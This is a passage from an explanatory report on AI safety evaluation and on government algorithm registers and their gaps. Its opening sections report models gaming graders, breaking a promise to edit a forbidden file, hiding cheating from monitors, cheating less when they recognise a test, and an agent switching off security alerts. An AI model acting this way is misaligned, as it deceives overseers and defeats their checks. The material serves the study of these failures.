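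Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct purpose of the test raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. The models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the purpose had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* gives the figures for one model, GPT-6.1 Sol:

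| What the researchers told the model | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| The test checks whether it respects warnings | 92% |
| The test checks whether it resists *prompt injection*, malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads | 18% |

The model and the test were the same in both rows. The result in the second row probably arose because a model on guard against hidden instructions treats a genuine warning as an attack and ignores it. A developer could therefore improve the score by stating the purpose of the test in the prompt, without making the model any safer.

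A similar misreading can happen outside a test. In a case SEIKOURI describes, a user told an OpenAI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security alerts and switched them off.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) sets out the strengths and limits of the company's tests, monitoring and audits. According to SEIKOURI, OpenAI now finds that each new generation of its models recognises or suspects tests more often, so a scenario that looked real to one generation may look staged to the next. The November experiment suggests that this need not make models look safer than they are. But it does make generations harder to compare on the same test.

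Hobbhahn's results and Hsu and Arnesen's can both be right. Awareness of a test might matter mainly because it leads a model to guess what the graders want, and the guess can help or hurt. A study by Apollo Research and OpenAI fits this explanation. As the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost) reports in *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), the researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents with opposite claims:

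- One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying.
- The other learned that the leaders valued finishing the task but the grader rewarded honesty.

Each copy then promised a supervisor not to edit a certain file, but could finish its task only by editing it. With a late training version of o3, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. A model that cared about its leaders' wishes would have done the reverse. This is strong evidence that the training version was trying to satisfy the grader. The o3 that OpenAI released and newer models may not do so to the same degree.

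### How a penalty can hide misconduct

When a developer penalises a model for cheating, the penalty applies only to cheating that somebody detects, so the model can avoid it either by behaving better or by getting caught less often.

Baker and colleagues saw the second outcome in an experiment that Hochberg cites. They penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model detected cheating. After prolonged training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. A developer who looked only for stated intent would have thought the penalty had worked. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may need to avoid strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, even if the model performs worse as a result.

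Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, compares the process to natural selection. He recalls an experiment in which a researcher tested digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves) and removed any that copied too fast. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying while it lasted. Hochberg thinks selection also happens between models, and gives Meta's 27 private versions as an example. Choosing the version that scores highest may select for skill at taking tests rather than better behaviour.

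In his mathematical model, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each task it appears to complete. In the table, which uses invented numbers, honest work reduces the agent's payoff by 0.30, cheating reduces it by 0.05, and hiding the cheating reduces it by another 0.05. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating but only 30% of hidden cheating, and any cheating it catches earns no reward. Under the penalty, hidden cheating is therefore worth an average of 1 − 0.30 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.60, where 0.30 is the expected loss from being caught.

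| What the agent does | No penalty | Penalty for detected cheating | No reward for any cheating | Penalty, plus pay for honest reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works honestly on a solvable task | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gives up on an impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats openly | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cheats and hides it | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Correctly reports that a task is impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

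Without a penalty, the agent cheats openly on every task. With one, it works honestly on tasks it is sure it can solve, because honest work is worth 0.70 there and hidden cheating 0.60, but it cheats covertly on tasks it knows are impossible. If it thinks a task has a probability p of being impossible, honest work is worth (1 − p) × 0.70, so it switches to hidden cheating once p exceeds about 14%. The penalty alone would stop cheating on impossible tasks only if the monitor caught more than 90% of hidden cheating.

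Two other responses work better in this example. The first is to repair the fault that makes cheating possible, which removes the reward for all cheating, but developers can only repair faults they know about. The second is to give a reward of 0.80 for a correct report that a task is impossible, check a fifth of the reports and give nothing for those found to be false. Hidden cheating is then no longer worthwhile, but the agent reports any task with more than about a 7% chance of being impossible, so it gives up on many tasks it could have solved. In Hochberg's simulations, such rewards often failed to displace hidden cheating unless they began before the penalty did.

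The July incident fits the part of the model about impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. But in their reasoning the agents talked openly about tampering, and Hochberg doesn't claim that earlier penalties had taught them to hide it.

He also reanalysed 266 training runs from a study that penalised coding models whenever a *probe*, a program that reads a model's internal activity, detected signs of deception. After training, 119 of the runs had low probe scores, which were supposed to indicate honesty. In 75 of those, the model's pass rate on the tests it could see was more than ten percentage points higher than its pass rate on all the tests, including hidden ones. A gap that large shows that a model can have a low probe score and still do poor work, though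 it doesn't prove that the model cheated.

In the same runs, however, stronger penalties generally went with better behaviour, even though the probe was an unreliable guide to which models had improved. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, but in only 13 of 90 with the strongest penalty. Hochberg acknowledges this pattern, and says that nobody has tested whether his conditions hold in the training of real language models. Several laboratory experiments show that penalties can select for concealment, but nobody knows how often they do so in commercial training. Because of this risk, OpenAI leaves the rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample.

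### Gaming, overfitting or improvement

Suppose the benefits chatbot scored 81% in May and scores 92% in November on the same 200 questions. There are at least three ways this could have happened:

- **Deliberate gaming.** The vendor obtained the questions and trained the chatbot on them.
- **Unintended overfitting.** Every week the vendor's engineers tried a few changes and kept whichever version did best on the questions. Nobody meant to cheat, but the chatbot gradually came to fit those 200 questions better than others.
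- **Real improvement.** The engineers found that the chatbot had the rules on part-time work wrong, and corrected them.

The public sees the same eleven-point rise in each case. Ulurmak and Kurban warn against diagnosing the cause of a misleading score from its symptoms, and different kinds of evidence are needed to separate these three:

| Evidence | Gaming | Overfitting | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
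| Score on new questions about the same rules | Most of the gain disappears | Much of the gain disappears | Most of the gain remains |
| Records of training data and versions tried | Staff knowingly used the test or hid results | Staff reused the test many times without hiding it | A specific change explains the gain |
| Advice to real claimants | Little better | Little better | Better |

Testing a system on new questions distinguishes real improvement from gaming and overfitting, which is one reason some raters keep their tests hidden or change them regularly. New questions don't distinguish gaming from overfitting, because the difference depends on what the vendor's staff knew and intended. An outsider would need a log or an auditor to find that out, since the evidence can come only from the vendor's records or employees. A claimant loses the same amount of money either way, but a regulator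 has to know which it was when deciding whether to fine the vendor.

New questions are also not enough if the model may be recognising tests, since it may recognise the new ones too. Hochberg suggests comparing the monitor used in training with a second one that the developer has kept out of training. Suppose an agent secretly cheats on 10% of its tasks, and the first monitor catches 30% of those cases and the second 70%. They will flag 3% and 7% of all tasks, and the difference suggests that the agent is still cheating. If it has stopped, neither monitor has any cheating to flag. The comparison fails if the agent evades both monitors equally well, and it can mislead if one monitor raises more false alarms.

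Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. An informal study of one of these models gives reasons for caution. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong writer peralice tested Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks designed to tempt models into cheating. It hardly ever cheated on most of them, but its average rate across all the tasks was about 10%, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model.

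For one task on which Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour:

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line hardly affected the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by about four-fifths. This fits Hsu and Arnesen's findings that mentioning an evaluation changes little but its purpose matters, because a line about measuring *behaviour* gives a clue to the purpose. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap.

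The fall from 57% to 34% happened without the added line, so some of the improvement may be real. The fall may also mean that Fable 5.2 sometimes recognises a trap without help. The study took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Peralice had also called the model paranoid in an earlier title, but dropped that title.

A stronger check would compare the models in ordinary work. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method in which researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details and have the new model respond in the earlier model's place. Because the conversations really took place, the new model has less reason to suspect a test. But only the developer has a large supply of such conversations, so outsiders need its permission to repeat the check.

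## What government algorithm registers contain and leave out

Algorithm registers rely on a government's power to order its own departments to publish, whereas outsiders need a developer's permission to test its models on real conversations. A register also requires less of a department than a score does, since the department only has to list the systems it runs and describe them truthfully. Compulsory publication should therefore be more likely to produce a complete and useful record here than elsewhere.

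Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their registers in 2020. Das and colleagues count the two cities among the earliest adopters and note that the cities' structured descriptions inspired calls for similar schemes elsewhere. By June 2026 Amsterdam had 69 descriptions in the Dutch national register, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Several national governments now have their own schemes, which differ on who must publish and what an entry must cover.

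### Who has to publish

The Dutch national register was still voluntary in July 2025. That month, in *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve*, the country's data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) called for a legal duty to register algorithms. More than half of Dutch municipalities and more than three-quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered nothing.

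Canada published its first federal register in November 2025 to fulfil a government commitment. Since February 2025, Australia has required most federal agencies to post a statement about their use of AI, but only as a matter of policy. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, point out that an agency faces no consequences for ignoring the policy and that courts are unlikely to enforce it. In the United Kingdom, the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* says the standard is mandatory for government departments, and for other national bodies that deliver frontline services or deal directly with the public.

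The United States has the strongest legal basis of the five. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* traces the duty to keep an inventory to a presidential order and an act of Congress. The White House budget office, OMB, decides what agencies must report. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that OMB also told agencies to stop using any "high-impact" AI that still lacked the required safeguards on 3 April 2026. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

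| Scheme | Who must publish | What one entry covers | Latest known size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands: Algorithm Register | Nobody, as of July 2025 | One algorithm, whether or not it is AI | 1,450 descriptions (June 2026) |
| Canada: AI Register | Federal bodies, under a government commitment | One AI system | 409 systems (November 2025) |
| Australia: transparency statements | Most federal agencies, under a policy | A whole agency's use of AI | 110 statements (late 2025) |
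| United Kingdom: transparency records | Departments and some other national bodies, under a policy | One tool that significantly influences decisions or deals with the public | 125 records (2026) |
| United States: use case inventories | Federal agencies except defence and intelligence, by law | One use of AI | 3,611 uses (2025 inventory) |
| European Union: high-risk database | Mainly providers of high-risk systems, by law | One high-risk AI system | Main duties postponed |

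The registers' sizes are not comparable because one Australian statement may cover dozens of systems, and the Dutch and British schemes can include simple rule-based programs that AI-only schemes would leave out.

The EU database will have a narrower purpose. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the database focuses on the supply of products, so providers must register a high-risk system before they sell it or put it into use. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act also requires public authorities to register their use of such systems, but it puts entries on law enforcement, migration and border control in a non-public section. Registration depends on the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems, so the database is unlikely to contain many entries before December 2027.

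None of the five national schemes would have required the city benefits office to register its chatbot. The North American and Australian schemes cover federal bodies, the British one only recommends that local government take part, and the Dutch one left the choice to each organisation. Local government makes many of the decisions about housing, schools and social support that matter most to people's daily lives.

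### Systems that nobody lists

A reader can't tell from a register alone what is missing. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* gives the best measurement of what is missing, because the auditors started by asking organisations what they used. Seventy government organisations reported in 2024 that they were using or had used 433 AI systems. Only 5%, about 22, appeared in the Algorithm Register.

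That figure is a little unfair to the register, because 167 of the 433 systems were experimental and organisations had already stopped using another 141. It is not obvious that a public register needs to include either kind. But even if every registered system were among the remaining 125, the register would have covered less than a fifth of them.

In the United States, gaps have come to light less systematically, through a lawsuit and a conference speech. Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, describes records listing the AI tools of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Three advocacy groups obtained the records by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports a figure that the bureau's head of AI gave in a conference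 speech.

| Organisation | Source of the fuller list | Systems or uses on it | Publicly listed | Share listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 Dutch government organisations, 2024 | Answers to auditors | 433 | About 22 | 5% |
| ICE, May 2024 | Records released in a lawsuit | About 42 | 23 | 55% |
| FBI, 2026 | An official's speech | 139 | 50 | 36% |

Timing may explain most of the FBI's gap. Its public list dates from January, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that later approvals will appear in the next annual inventory. Gaps can also close. The released records show 62 active AI systems at Customs and Border Protection, another part of DHS, and Mackler notes that the agency's public page now lists about 60. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that DHS's inspector general found 66 uses that the department had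 listed internally but left out of its public reporting without a formal justification.

In each of these cases, somebody had to find a second list to learn what the register left out. Zhao's proof about agent logs applies here too, because readers can't confirm from a register alone that it is complete.

Outsiders sometimes notice that a system is missing from a register because the people it affects already know it by name. Canada's immigration department uses a tool called Chinook to help process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. Lawyers and researchers have criticised it for years, but Das and colleagues found no system of that name among the register's 409 entries. They acknowledge that the department may have listed it under another name, but an applicant who searched for "Chinook" would still find nothing.

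Australia had a more basic problem, because in August 2025 there was no public list of the agencies that had to publish statements. Weatherall and colleagues started with a list of 224 federal bodies and other entries, searched the web as an interested citizen might, and then checked individual agencies' websites. The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the scheme, later gave them its own list of 92 bodies. The researchers understood that the agency considered all 92 compliant. The list included a health agency that had closed in 2014, and the researchers could find neither a statement nor a website for it.

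They also identified 30 bodies that might be in scope but for which they found no statement, including the Reserve Bank of Australia and the National Disability Insurance Agency. These bodies may not all have needed to publish their own, because the policy only encourages certain public corporations to take part and a parent agency's statement may cover some bodies. The official count of 92 out of 92 did not show that there were open questions about the other 30.

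Britain has a similar gap. The government promised to publish records for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that it met this goal by the end of the year and had published 125 records at the time of writing. In February 2026 an MP asked how many AI tools were in live use across central government. The minister, Ian Murray, replied in *Government Departments* (2026) that there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool". Departments may well have published a record for every tool on their lists, but without a central tally outsiders can't tell how complete those lists were.

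An organisation may leave AI systems out of a register because it doesn't know it has them. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* describes an audit of ten agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales. Half had no formal AI strategy, and only one had considered AI in its procurement documents and contracts. An agency that hasn't done this may not notice if a supplier adds an AI feature to software it already uses.

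When a government body has no entries in a register, readers may not be able to tell whether it uses no algorithms or hasn't described them. In June 2026 Utrecht had 45 descriptions in the Dutch register and The Hague had 43. Maastricht had joined but published nothing, and Gouda had not joined. It would be surprising if cities of that size used no algorithms worth describing, but the dashboard doesn't show whether they do. Australian statements are clearer on this point, because an agency that uses no AI is expected to declare it. Of the 110 statements that Weatherall and colleagues read, 14 declared that the agency used no AI.

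### Systems classified out of scope

Every register has to exclude some uses of AI, or departments would spend too much time describing trivial ones. OMB decided that it was impracticable to require a separate entry for every use of ordinary commercial software. Under its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies instead certify once a year that such uses exist, although they must still list any that are high-impact. This is sensible for a program that drafts emails, but the American total therefore leaves out some of the AI that civil servants use most.

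A definition can also exclude systems that do serious harm. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of simple programs that award or claim back subsidies and benefits. These may contain no AI and so fall outside the EU database, yet a mistake in one can take money from thousands of people. The Dutch register covers such programs, which is a good reason to keep it after the EU database opens.

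A more common problem is that organisations rate the risk of their own systems. High-risk systems will have to meet extra conditions under the EU's rules, and Dutch organisations put most of their AI systems in the "minimal risk" class. Ewout Irrgang, vice-president of the Court of Audit, said organisations have an incentive to do this to avoid having to satisfy all the requirements. The auditors did not report how many systems were in the wrong class. Two-thirds of the systems were mainly for internal work, such as turning speech into text, so many of the low ratings are probably right.

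American agencies face the same incentive. A high-impact use requires testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, trained staff and a way for people to appeal. If the agency decides that the use is not high-impact, those requirements no longer apply. FedScoop reported in April 2026 that several agencies had edited their inventories around the 3 April deadline, some adding detail and some removing the high-impact label. The timing looks suspicious, but a deadline also gives officials a reason to check labels they had applied too cautiously.

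DHS's revised inventory, which it posted in July 2026, has examples of several kinds:

| DHS system | Change or decision | Explanation published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | Lost its high-impact label, and DHS erased the safeguards it had described | None |
| Consular Consolidated Database | Lost its high-impact label | Officers use it as an advanced search tool, not as a principal basis for decisions |
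| License Plate Capture and Analysis | Moved from deployed back to "pilot", and DHS erased its safeguard fields | None |
| Answer Engine, a screening tool for transport security | Gained the high-impact label | None, but DHS described its safeguards |

The licence plate tool had been operational since September 2025. Its new label as a pilot matters because pilots that are small and short enough are exempt from the minimum safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that when DHS decides a system is less risky than it first thought, "the file gets thinner". He wants a written reason for every downgrade, which seems reasonable given that the department provided one for the consular database.

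ICE uses a system called ELITE to extract addresses from warrants and criminal records. According to EconoTimes, DHS presumed that ELITE was high-impact and then decided that it was not. In its entry for the system, DHS explains that officers review and validate the leads before they act. That reason is plausible, but the addresses ELITE extracts may still determine which homes officers visit. Whether the output is a principal basis for a visit depends on how thoroughly officers check it, which the published description doesn't specify.

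Registers can also list systems that are not AI. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at the two cybersecurity uses in DHS's inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that one of the two was not AI. DHS had not been checking whether its entries were correctly characterised, and it introduced a fuller review that October.

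### Fields filled in without information

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 early American agency inventories that listed any AI uses. Some inventories omitted required facts, such as whether a system was already in operation.

DHS's January 2026 inventory did better on that test. EconoTimes reports that GAO found the required information in the entries. Law enforcement was the most common application, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), so the entries cover some of the most sensitive AI in government. EconoTimes also describes the later entry for Mobile Fortify, an app that lets ICE officers send a person's face or fingerprints to matching systems run by the border agency. Asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, DHS wrote, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have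 been established." It gave no monitoring results or error rate. ICE added that it doesn't own, train, test or evaluate the matching models.

GAO checked whether the required information was present, and its finding was correct on that point. But OMB's form accepts an assurance where a reader would want a number, so someone the app has misidentified learns from the check only that the form was complete.

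Australia's statements show how a badly written question produces empty answers. The official standard asks about uses in which the public may deal with AI directly, or feel a significant impact from it, without human review. The Treasury answered that it has no such uses. Weatherall and colleagues point out that this is compatible with any of the following:

- members of the public never deal directly with the Treasury's AI;
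- the AI affects them, but not significantly;
- they do deal with it, or it affects them significantly, but a person intervenes.

In 19 of the 110 statements, the agency had repeated or paraphrased the standard in this way. The researchers call such answers "literal compliance" and mostly blame the standard, which combines three questions that they recommend asking separately. Another 14 statements didn't address human oversight, including seven from agencies that were using AI. The researchers couldn't tell from five statements whether the agency used AI. One of these came from the online safety regulator, which wrote that it "may employ AI" in various functions. One team member coded all the statements, so a second reader might have counted a few differently.

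Some vague descriptions probably reflect caution. The Australian Federal Police wrote that it was exploring ways to "enrich data" so that staff could process large amounts of it more efficiently. The researchers note that this could mean cleaning up a noisy recording or predicting who will commit a crime. The police may have good reasons not to publish their methods, but they could say which of these it was without helping criminals.

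In Canada's register, about 100 of the 409 entries don't specify the system's data practices. Das and colleagues also found that departments wrote at length about technical capability and time savings, but seldom about how staff learn to use a system, when it tends to fail or how an officer should treat its output. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, which helps flag high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but its entry has almost nothing on how officers review the matches. A traveller would want to know whether a match is a hint to the officer or automatically triggers a search.

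This criticism has limits, because 86% of the Canadian systems are for government employees, and many are translation or document tools with little to disclose. The researchers studied the wording of the entries, not the systems, and their coding involved interpretation. Departments may train their staff well without mentioning it. Still, Canada already requires published impact assessments for automated decision systems, and a separate study cited by Das and colleagues found publicly available assessments for only 4% of 303 automated government tools. In the Netherlands, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found a fundamental rights assessment for only 5% of registered algorithms in July 2025.

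Some fields are empty because the organisation has no information to publish, and better forms would not fix those. The Court of Audit found that Dutch organisations didn't know whether 35% of the AI systems they were using met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set goals beforehand. They had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems. Entering "unknown" for these would be honest and, though embarrassing, more useful than a sentence about efficiency.

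Some entries are good. IP Australia, which registers trade marks, explained that it has a fully automated checking tool that the public uses directly. Bowman praised ICE's entry on a translation tool because it includes the vendor's name, the risks and how the agency reduces them. Neither agency seems to have needed to reveal anything secret to disclose this information.

### Entries gone stale

Until July 2026, the inventory listed the translation tool that ICE uses in immigration interviews as not yet deployed. The revised entry gives a start date of June 2025, so officers had been using a high-impact tool for about a year before the public could learn of it. The inventory also listed the Coast Guard's system for spotting people in distress in the water as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024. DHS corrected that record only when it retired the system. An earlier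 inspector general audit found 13 uses that DHS had documented at least a year late, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*.

Annual reporting makes some delay unavoidable. An agency that launches a tool in February can wait until the following January to list it and still meet OMB's minimum. The entire case of someone in immigration detention may begin and end in that time. OMB encourages agencies to update more often. DHS's July revision came months late but was better than leaving the January version in place all year.

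Updating a register can remove the evidence that a tool existed. DHS marked ICE's Hurricane Score as retired, so a person who received a high score can still find out about the tool. It had been in use since 2019 and rated from one to five how likely people were to abscond during their immigration cases. In the same revision, DHS deleted the entry for AskTSA, an assistant that sorted travellers' questions, without giving a reason. That deletion is unlikely to hurt anyone, but the department could delete a more important entry in the same way.

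Outsiders can keep the history themselves. The APS AI Tracker's *Australian Electoral Commission* page has followed that agency's transparency statement since November 2025, and records three changes of substance across six versions:

- **February 2026.** The commission disclosed that all its staff could use Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and stated that people count votes by hand.
- **August 2026.** It dropped a promise not to use AI in any interaction with the public. The new text only stops AI from giving authoritative advice or making decisions on its own in such interactions. A requirement that staff complete training before using Copilot disappeared as well.
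- **October 2026.** It made AI training compulsory for everyone who uses its systems, and ruled out autonomous AI decisions on who may vote, how votes are counted and who has won.

The commission's commitments therefore became looser in August and in some respects stricter in October. A voter who read only the current statement would see the firm commitment on counting votes but not the broader promise that had been removed. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the tracker's summaries, so they may contain mistakes, but each one links to the words that changed. A government could let readers make the same comparison by keeping every dated version of an entry online. This would be a simple form of the tamper-evident logs that engineers have proposed for AI systems.

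### When the number of entries becomes the score

Governments and reporters like to describe registers by their size. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that American agencies listed 3,611 uses, 105% more than the 1,757 for 2024. But PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives 2,133 uses for 2024, from 41 agencies. The lower figure may come from an earlier version of the same inventory. The choice of baseline makes a large difference:

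| Comparison with the 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory | Growth |
| --- | --- |
| 1,757 uses in 2024 | 105% |
| 2,133 uses in 2024 | 69% |
| Average per reporting agency, up from 52 (41 agencies) to 64 (56 agencies) | 24% |

If both sources count agencies the same way, the last row suggests that much of the growth came from agencies that had not reported before. This fits the finding in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* that the number of participating agencies rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 by 2025. The total therefore reflects both more use of AI and more reporting of it, and can't be used to measure either one separately.

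It is unclear whether a high number of listed uses is good. FedScoop (2026) reported that DHS's January inventory had more than 200 uses, up nearly 37% since July 2025, which supporters of disclosure could take as a sign of openness and critics of immigration enforcement as a sign of expansion. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) called the department one of the government's most prolific adopters of AI because it ranked third by number of listed uses. By that measure, an agency that hid half its systems would appear to use less AI than it does.

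Officials can also easily change the number of entries in a register without changing what the public knows. Canada's broadcasting regulator built a chatbot called CANChat, and several other departments have adopted or adapted it. Officials could list it once, or once for each department. An agency that wants to look transparent can split a large system into five entries and add a few harmless office tools. One that wants to avoid attention can merge five systems into a single entry, or classify the awkward ones as out of scope. The entries can be accurate in all of these cases.

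Coverage, the share of systems in use that appear in the register, is more informative than the number of entries. Suppose a ministry runs 40 systems and lists 10 of them. A year later it runs 100 and lists 20. The number of entries has doubled, but coverage has fallen from 25% to 20%, and the number of unlisted systems has risen from 30 to 80.

A department can also game coverage if it supplies both the number of tools in scope and the number published. Britain's promise applied to tools that departments had themselves identified as in scope, so a department that searched less thoroughly had fewer records to write. A checklist for each entry has a similar weakness, because an entry can include every required element without making clear how AI is used. The APS AI Tracker finds all eight elements of the official standard in the Australian Electoral Commission's current statement, but on the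 same page describes the commission's use of AI with the public as "unclear".

The Dutch register grew by 40%, from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026, while the number of participating organisations rose by only 9%. Most of the growth therefore seems to have come from organisations that had already joined. The Court of Audit's 5% figure dates from 2024, so finding out whether the register is catching up with the systems in use would require a new count of those systems.

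## Whether required disclosure has changed conduct

Published information can hold an organisation to account only if somebody uses it. But having to publish may also change conduct even if nobody reads the result, because an official who has to describe a system may discover that nobody has tested it for years.

### Who uses the Dutch registers

Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, examined both possibilities in the Netherlands by interviewing 27 people and analysing 33 policy documents. Some interviewees worked for public organisations that publish register entries. The others worked for oversight authorities and outside watchdogs, the most likely users of those entries.

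The watchdogs and oversight authorities did not find the registers useful. This may be partly because oversight authorities can demand the original documents and so have less need of a public summary. The finding still weakens the case for registers as a means of accountability, since these authorities have the staff and standing to question an agency and most citizens have neither. Nieuwenhuizen also found that public organisations choose what to disclose, which partly supports critics who say governments list only algorithms that are unlikely to cause political trouble.

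Her interviews did suggest that registers could discipline the organisations that fill them in. She concludes that registers are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for those organisations, but not yet a meaningful tool for transparency. She describes the disciplining effect as potential, and interviews can't establish whether it made any algorithm fairer or more accurate.

The Dutch competition and consumer authority, ACM, illustrates what the effect might look like. In Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026), Kari Spijker, who works on algorithm governance at ACM, says registering forced it to decide what it counted as an algorithm. ACM then updated and expanded its internal register and asked whether its systems were up to standard. It had 15 entries in the national register by February 2026 and expected to add more. It describes some of them only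 in broad terms, because companies could use the details to evade its investigations.

This account appeared on a government website that encourages other bodies to register, and it does not mention any algorithm that ACM fixed or dropped as a result. Much of the benefit also seems to have come from the internal list, which a government could require without publishing it. The case for a public register therefore depends on whether officials take more care when the public can read what they write.

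*The map is not the territory* (2025), a workshop paper on Rotterdam's register, reports that the city's Court of Auditors could not tell whom the register was meant to inform. Its entries were too technical for most citizens and not technical enough for experts. The paper suggests using entries to direct readers to existing documents. For example, Rotterdam's caseworkers use a program called Avola to help decide who is eligible for welfare, and legal experts check that its rules match the law. An entry could link to a plain explanation for claimants and to the experts' check for auditors. This would help only where someone has done such a check, and Dutch organisations often don't know how well their AI systems work.

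Britain's Government Digital Service has used a different test of success. It reports that in March 2026 it evaluated how well its algorithmic transparency records increase public understanding and trust. Its progress page describes an analysis of the published records but gives no results. Such an analysis can show whether the records are clear, but measuring trust in the government would require asking the public. Trust is also an odd target, because an honest record of a faulty system should make people trust that system less. A department that wanted a good result would therefore have a reason to leave out the error rate.

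### Seven years of wrong risk scores

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and judges on suspects and convicted people. In each advisory case, its staff use OXREC, a formula that uses thirteen facts about a person, such as age, sex and drug misuse, to estimate the chance of reoffending within two years. Staff may depart from the result if they give reasons. OXREC is used in about 44,000 cases a year, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

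On 12 February 2026 the Inspectorate of Justice and Security published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("high-risk use of algorithms"), which found that OXREC had not made a correct prediction since the service adopted it in 2018. The main faults were of several kinds:

| Fault | Effect | Where it lay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The formulas for people in detention and people outside it were swapped | Estimates too low for detainees and too high for others | Software |
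| The weight for drug problems was 0.512 instead of 0.571 | Estimates of general reoffending too low for people with drug problems | Software |
| The service counted everyone as free of severe mental illness | Estimates too low for people who had one | Choice of inputs |
| The weights came from Swedish prisoners of 2001–2009, and 11 of the 13 definitions had changed | Possibly less accurate predictions | Data and definitions |
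| The formula used income and a score for the person's neighbourhood | Possible discrimination against people with a migration background | Choice of inputs |

The software also wrongly treated people detained for less than six months as if they had not been detained. Because the formulas were swapped, this error happened to give those people the right one.

The inspectors simulated all possible inputs, with and without the faults. For general reoffending, the faults put about 14% of the simulated cases in too low a risk category and 7% in too high a one. For violent reoffending, the figures were about 4% and 2%. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026) refers to wrong estimates in about a quarter of cases. That may be the share with at least one wrong category, which on these figures must lie between 21% and 27%.

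Nobody knows how much harm this did. The inspectors found 97 published court judgments that cite an OXREC estimate, but they did not examine how much the estimates influenced the service's advice or the courts' decisions. The service's director, Jessica Westerik, told Dutch television that she could not rule out that the errors had led to early releases or longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely.

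When the inspectors did their work in 2025, the national algorithm register did not include OXREC or three other tools that the service uses to assess men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The service planned to add all four by the end of that year. The register therefore could not have exposed the faults, and the case can't prove that registers fail to expose such faults.

The OXREC case suggests that an ordinary entry would not have been enough. A scientific journal had published the tool's formula and weights in 2019, and every advisory report to a court named the tool and gave the percentage it had produced. The inspectors even concluded that the service was transparent about its use of risk algorithms. An entry would have described the formula as designed, but the worst errors were in the software that implemented it. A defence lawyer could in principle have recalculated the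 percentage from her client's thirteen answers and noticed that it was wrong, but few lawyers would think to check a court document that way. The inspectors found the errors by reading the program's code, version history and design documents.

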